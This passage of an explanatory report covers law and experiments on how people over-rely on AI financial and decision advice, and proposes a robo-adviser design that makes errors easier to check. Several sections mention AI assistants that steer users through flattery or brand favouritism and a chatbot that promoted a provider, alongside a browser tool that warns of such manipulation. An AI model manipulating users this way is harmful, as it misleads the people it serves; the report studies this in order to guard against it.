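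Some clients already combine human and automated advice by consulting a general chatbot as well as their adviser. Research by Gerri Spassova and Mauricio Palmeira, reported in InvestmentNews' *Advisors risk damaging trust when clients turn to AI for validation* (2026), suggests that advisers may react badly when clients seek a second opinion from an AI. That reaction could discourage clients from raising doubts that the adviser is there to resolve.

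### The legal right to a person

European law gives people a right to human intervention in some automated decisions, but ordinary savings advice mostly falls outside it. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. A firm may make such a decision if a contract requires it or the person has consented, but the person can then ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the result.

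The right to human review typically applies to an applicant whom software refuses a loan. It probably does not apply to a saver who can reject a recommendation, because the saver makes the final decision. The right is also weaker than it sounds. Tech Policy Press' *Human in the Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* points out the lack of guidance on how to judge the quality of a human review after the fact. A reviewer who rereads the same file and confirms the refusal may satisfy the applicant's request without learning anything new.

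Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires firms to ensure that people can oversee high-risk AI systems, but it does not give customers the right to speak to those people. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing people's creditworthiness but, as Greubel and colleagues note, does not expressly include personalised investment advice, so the oversight duty will generally not apply to robo-advisers.

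The duty was due to apply to lenders from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it, to December 2027 at the latest, and an amending regulation followed in 2026. In late 2026, the duty therefore probably does not yet bind lenders. Since 2 August 2026, a separate duty has required that people be told they are dealing with an AI unless this is obvious. The Bayreuth investors would not have learned from this disclosure which provider the chatbot was promoting.

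Financial law gives savers more protection. Under MiFID II, the main EU law on investment services, a chatbot that recommends a particular fund based on a client's circumstances generally counts as giving investment advice. The firm must then check that the fund is suitable, manage conflicts of interest and act in the client's best interests, whether or not a person is involved. MiFID II also bans incentives for staff to recommend one product when another would suit the client better. Greubel and colleagues want regulators to clarify that a comparable limit applies to programming an AI to favour a product. They also propose that firms screen out any product that leaves the client worse off than an equivalent one in all market conditions, unless the firm can document a reason specific to that client.

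## Designs meant to make people check the advice

Because reviewers miss errors, clients also need to check advice themselves, but an explanation alone rarely gets them to do so. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits. They can solve the problem alone, check the advice or accept it. Accepting takes almost no effort but risks following an error. By this reasoning, people should check when checking is much easier than solving the problem, and when a right answer is worth the effort.

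On this account, an explanation reduces over-reliance only if it makes the advice easier to check. Vasconcelos and colleagues think many earlier experiments found no benefit because using the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task. For example, reading an AI's reasons for its answer to a comprehension question can be as much work as reading the passage.

### The maze experiments

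To test this, the researchers asked people which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some people saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the AI's route, either highlighted on the maze or written beside it as a list of steps ("left, left, up"). When the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall. Either explanation could therefore reveal the error, but people had to trace every step of the written one to find it.

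People given only the AI's suggestion followed wrong advice more often in medium mazes, 25 squares across, than in mazes 10 squares across. Highlighting the route made no clear difference at either size, but it reduced over-reliance and raised accuracy in the hardest mazes, which were 50 squares across. Written directions led to more over-reliance than highlighting in both the medium and the hardest mazes, and did no better than the suggestion alone. These comparisons involved 510 people.

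In an exploratory test, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, which made errors even easier to see. None of the 15 people who saw this version followed a wrong suggestion. The group was tiny, but the result suggests that people rarely accept advice they can see is wrong.

Rewards also affected over-reliance: in hard mazes, 114 people over-relied less when a correct answer earned 50 cents than when it earned one cent. In a final experiment, people could give up part of their pay for an explanation, and they gave up about 19 percentage points more of it for a highlighted route than for written directions. This result gives the theory some independent support. Without a separate measure of how much people value an explanation, researchers could explain any disappointing result by deciding afterwards that checking must have taken too much effort.

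Higher stakes do not always help. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports an experiment in which access to AI advice lowered accuracy by about 18 percentage points. Adding stakes did not significantly change that loss, though it did reduce the extra confidence that people gained from the advice. The results may differ because anyone can trace a path through a maze, whereas extra motivation does little for a person who has no way to test an answer.

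### What this predicts for charts and chat

A chart should help when the reader can spot a mistaken figure at a glance, such as the wrong investment horizon. A chat reply is more like the written directions, because the saver has to read several sentences and compare them with their own situation. But if the figure is three tabs deep in a dashboard, asking for it in a chat takes less effort than looking for it, as the users of TalkToModel found.

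The mazes were also unusually favourable to explanations, because a route that crosses a wall must be wrong. A chart of the factors behind a savings plan rarely offers such proof. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that methods such as SHAP do not necessarily help people tell whether a prediction is right. A factor chart can therefore be easy to read without making the advice easier to check.

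The effort of checking cannot fully explain over-reliance either. If it did, an explanation that didn't help people check the advice would leave over-reliance unchanged, as the written directions did. But in the loan experiment, every explanation interface made people less likely to keep a correct answer when the AI was wrong. Those explanations probably also persuaded people or made the AI look more competent.

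### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing makes it harder to accept advice without thinking. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three versions on a task that lay people could manage. Their 199 participants chose the ingredient highest in carbohydrates from pictures of meals, then picked a replacement with fewer carbohydrates and a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time and explained its suggestions by listing the carbohydrates saved and the similarity in flavour.

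In one version, people had to choose before they saw the advice and could then change their answer. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the advice. In the third, they saw it only if they clicked a button. The researchers compared these with designs that showed the advice and explanation immediately, and with no AI.

| Result | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
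| Best replacement chosen, all meals | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Right ingredient removed when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI's wrong ingredient removed | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs more than tripled the share of people who found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong, though people using them still did much worse than people without AI. The designs did not improve decisions overall. Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that forcing also made people follow less of the correct advice, which would cancel out the gain. The three designs did not differ significantly from one another.

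People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most. When the AI was wrong, the forcing designs helped them choose both the ingredient to replace and its replacement, while others improved only at choosing the ingredient. This is discouraging for savings advice, because the novices who helped develop Robex found it hard to take any interest in the task. When the AI was wrong, people also tended to perform best with the designs they liked and trusted least.

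Deciding first is not enough, because participants in the loan experiment did so and still over-relied on the AI. *AI interventions as hypothesis cues*, a theoretical paper from October 2026, recommends that people also think of a plausible alternative and ask what evidence would show the AI to be wrong. The predicted benefit still needs testing, and the method may be too difficult for first-time savers, who may not know what an alternative portfolio would look like.

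### Mixed results from later studies

In the most discouraging study, three forcing measures failed to reduce the bias when 373 people used biased AI recommendations to make decisions about the risk of violence in psychiatric emergencies (Vejandla et al., 2026, summarised in *AI Watchdog* by Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong et al., 2026). The measures failed particularly among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking. The cost-benefit account suggests that this may be partly because thinking longer about a case does not help much if people cannot tell from the available information whether the recommendation is wrong.

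Changing the form of the advice may work better in such cases. In a 2022 experiment, *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts read summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline and decided whether to send medical help or the police. Biased advice swayed both groups when it was a recommendation, but not when it was a flag that only described the case. By analogy, a savings service could state how much a plan might lose and let the client judge whether that is acceptable.

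Withholding part of an explanation has also had limited success. De Jong and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, asked 264 people to find the shortest path through a network and 210 others to correct short texts. Partial explanations reduced over-reliance compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. If a full explanation makes errors easy to find, hiding part of it makes checking harder.

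The kind of thinking a design asks for also matters. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, studied 214 people who reviewed an AI's plan and draft for a writing task. Some had to identify the plan's assumptions, some had to answer what-if questions about changing a step, and some did both. Asking about assumptions reduced over-reliance most and did not increase mental effort. Doing both may have been no better, or even worse. People still thought the what-if questions were more helpful. Robex's adjustable chart, also a what-if tool, did not improve reliance, and the steered loan chat was no better than the ordinary one.

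Warnings are a gentler alternative to forcing. Poonsiriwong and colleagues built a browser tool that monitors a chat and warns the user when the assistant appears to be manipulating them, for example through flattery or by favouring a brand. They tested it with 150 people who planned a trip and prepared a work presentation with an assistant that sometimes steered them. Without the tool, people followed 71.7% of the steered recommendations. Warnings during the chat, when the manipulation occurred, cut this to 53.7%. When people also had to write a response to the warning, they followed 63.0%, which was not significantly different from the rate with no tool or with warnings alone. Briefing people about manipulation beforehand did not significantly reduce compliance.

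The warnings changed behaviour even though 80% of participants never flagged a manipulative message. But the main measure covered only steered recommendations, so it doesn't show whether people also became warier of good advice.

A general reminder that AI makes mistakes seems to be weaker. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026), people classified patterns of dark and light cells with help from a system that was wrong about one type of pattern. They misclassified 32% of those patterns with a warning and 35% without one, compared with 4% among people working without AI. In the second phase, the error rates were 15% with the warning and 24% without it. The warning may have helped people overcome the system's bias later more than it helped them resist the advice at the time.

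### Splitting the advice by source

Another approach is to show more of how the AI reached its answer. Mishra and colleagues' November 2026 study of used-car prices used advice based on both photographs of the car and its technical details. GPT-5.1 assessed the asking price from the photographs alone, from the details alone and from both together, each time giving a verdict of "reasonable" or "overpriced" and a short written explanation.

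All participants saw the overall verdict. Half also saw two separate verdicts, one based on the photographs and one on the details, and half of each group saw written explanations. The researchers expected the separate verdicts to be most useful when they conflicted. For example, a car might look well kept in the photographs but have too high a mileage for its price. A buyer who saw that conflict could look more closely.

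| What people saw | Followed right advice | Rejected wrong advice | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | 68% | 44% | 61.8% |
| Overall and separate verdicts | 72% | 36% | 63.1% |
| Overall verdict, explained | 72% | 40% | 63.9% |
| Overall and separate verdicts, all explained | 77% | 35% | 66.9% |

Explanations raised the share of correct decisions by 2.1 percentage points when people saw only the overall verdict, and by 3.8 points when they also saw the separate verdicts. The combined effect was statistically significant in the planned one-sided test. Splitting the advice into separate verdicts raised the share by an average of 2.2 points, which was not statistically significant.

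Nearly all of the overall gain in accuracy came from people following more advice. Between the first and last rows, the share of advice that people followed rose from 65% to 74%. With an AI that is right 75% of the time, following that much more advice at random would add about 4.6 points to accuracy, and the actual gain was 5.1. People did not become noticeably better at telling right advice from wrong, and they would still have been more accurate if they had accepted all the advice.

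When the separate verdicts agreed, showing them raised the share of right advice that people followed from 71% to 80%, but lowered the share of wrong advice they rejected from 37.5% to 25%. When the verdicts conflicted, showing them changed almost nothing. People seem to have treated agreement as confirmation, although the researchers had selected the cars so that the AI was equally accurate whether its verdicts agreed or not. The verdicts also came from the same language model, so they could share the same mistakes.

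A savings service could create the same false reassurance. If its "risk profile" and "goal analysis" both support a plan, a client may feel that two experts have approved it, even though both analyses assume the same wrong time horizon. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing separate assessments only when they conflict, explaining the conflict, and stating what it implies about reliability. They did not test these ideas, which would help only if conflict predicted errors.

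### A handbook that beat two chatbots

It may also be a mistake to begin with chat. In *AI-Mediated Negotiation*, Duddu, Parekh and colleagues (2026) built a chatbot called Trucey to coach people for difficult conversations at work, such as asking for a promotion. Trucey asked about the user's situation, gave advice in small steps and played their manager. An experiment with 267 people compared it with an ordinary chatbot and a static handbook.

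The handbook did better than both chatbots on psychological empowerment and usability (80.5 compared with 74.2 for usability). Trucey, however, reduced people's fear of the negotiation more than the ordinary chatbot did. In 15 interviews, participants said they wanted an overview before specific guidance. In a chat, they could scroll back through earlier messages but could not see everything the subject covered or how much remained. Duddu and colleagues recommend "map before path", which means giving an overview first and then having a conversation about the parts the user chooses.

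The experiment studied coaching, so participants did not have to accept or reject a recommendation that might be wrong. It therefore did not measure reliance on a prediction, and participants who felt empowered did not necessarily decide well. Duddu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure mental effort and could not separate the effect of interactivity from that of easy navigation. The people they interviewed were mostly early in technology careers and may have liked structure more than most people do.

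Still, a client choosing a savings plan may also want an overview first, because the time horizon, the possible loss, the fees and the expected return affect one another.

### A savings adviser that is easier to check

These findings suggest a design with four parts. Suppose a client has 20,000 euros for a deposit on a flat and needs it in two years, but typed "20" instead of "2" for the number of years in the questionnaire. The robo-adviser recommends putting 60% of the money in shares.

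The client would first see one chart comparing the recommended plan with a safer and a riskier one. It would also show the date when the service assumes they will need the money, the fees and the possible loss in a bad year. If shares fell by 40% and the rest held its value, the recommended plan would lose 4,800 euros. A short caption could explain how to read the chart, although in the X-ray study, combining text with heat maps helped only when the quality of the explanation matched that of the advice.

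Next to the accept button, the screen would then show one key fact to check: "This plan assumes you will not need the money before 2046." The client would enter the year they expect to need it. If they typed 2028, the two dates would appear side by side in a warning colour, and the service would recalculate the plan. This imitates the blue route in the maze, because the client only has to compare two dates and does not have to judge the right share of stocks.

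The fact should be one that only the client knows. If the questionnaire had correctly recorded a two-year horizon, the firm's software could detect that 60% in shares was too much and block the plan before anyone saw it. Asking the client to catch that error would shift the firm's work onto someone less able to do it.

The same screen would state specific limits, such as "We have not considered your debts or other large expenses." A client with an expensive loan can act on that more easily than on a general warning that the service may make mistakes. The limits would appear next to the decision because of the finding that warnings work better at the moment people need them.

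Clients would ask questions last, in a chat window beside the chart. The chat could answer "What if I need half the money earlier?" with figures calculated by the robo-adviser's own software. It should not defend the plan when the client objects. If the objection concerns something the service has not accounted for, the chat could offer a call with a human adviser.

| Part of the design | Closest test so far | What remains untested |
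|---|---|---|
| Overview chart first | Duddu and colleagues found a handbook more empowering and usable than chat for coaching | Whether an overview helps savers reject unsuitable plans |
| Questions second | TalkToModel helped people find facts about a model | Whether people resist a persuasive chat better after seeing a chart |
| Limits stated | Poonsiriwong and colleagues reduced compliance with steered recommendations through timely warnings | Whether specific limits help savers without putting them off good advice |
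| One key fact to check | Vasconcelos and colleagues made errors visible in mazes, and Ghosh and colleagues asked people about an AI plan's assumptions | Whether savers notice and correct a wrong horizon |

No study has tested the four parts together on savings advice. The key fact has the best support, because it is the only part whose closest tests measured over-reliance on an AI's errors. Having the client type the date is less certain to help, because requiring a written response added no clear benefit to the warnings in the browser tool. A simple question with two buttons might work as well, or clients might click through it without reading.

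Showing the possible loss could also do harm. Someone saving for a pension in 30 years may see "4,800 euros" and reject a plan that suits them well. A test would therefore need to include both suitable and unsuitable plans and count how many of each people accepted. Feedback on the adviser's past accuracy helped people discount a bad adviser in the experiments with persuasive chat, but it is not a practical substitute here because a savings plan may take years to prove unsuitable.

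Clients may also dislike the extra work. In the Communications of the ACM article *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, the researcher Riva argues that consumers typically abandon systems that demand mental effort, even when the effort would improve their decisions. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using the most effective measures only in the small share of cases where they are likely to improve the decision. One extra question may still be tolerable for a savings plan, since most clients will answer it once and not see it again for years.
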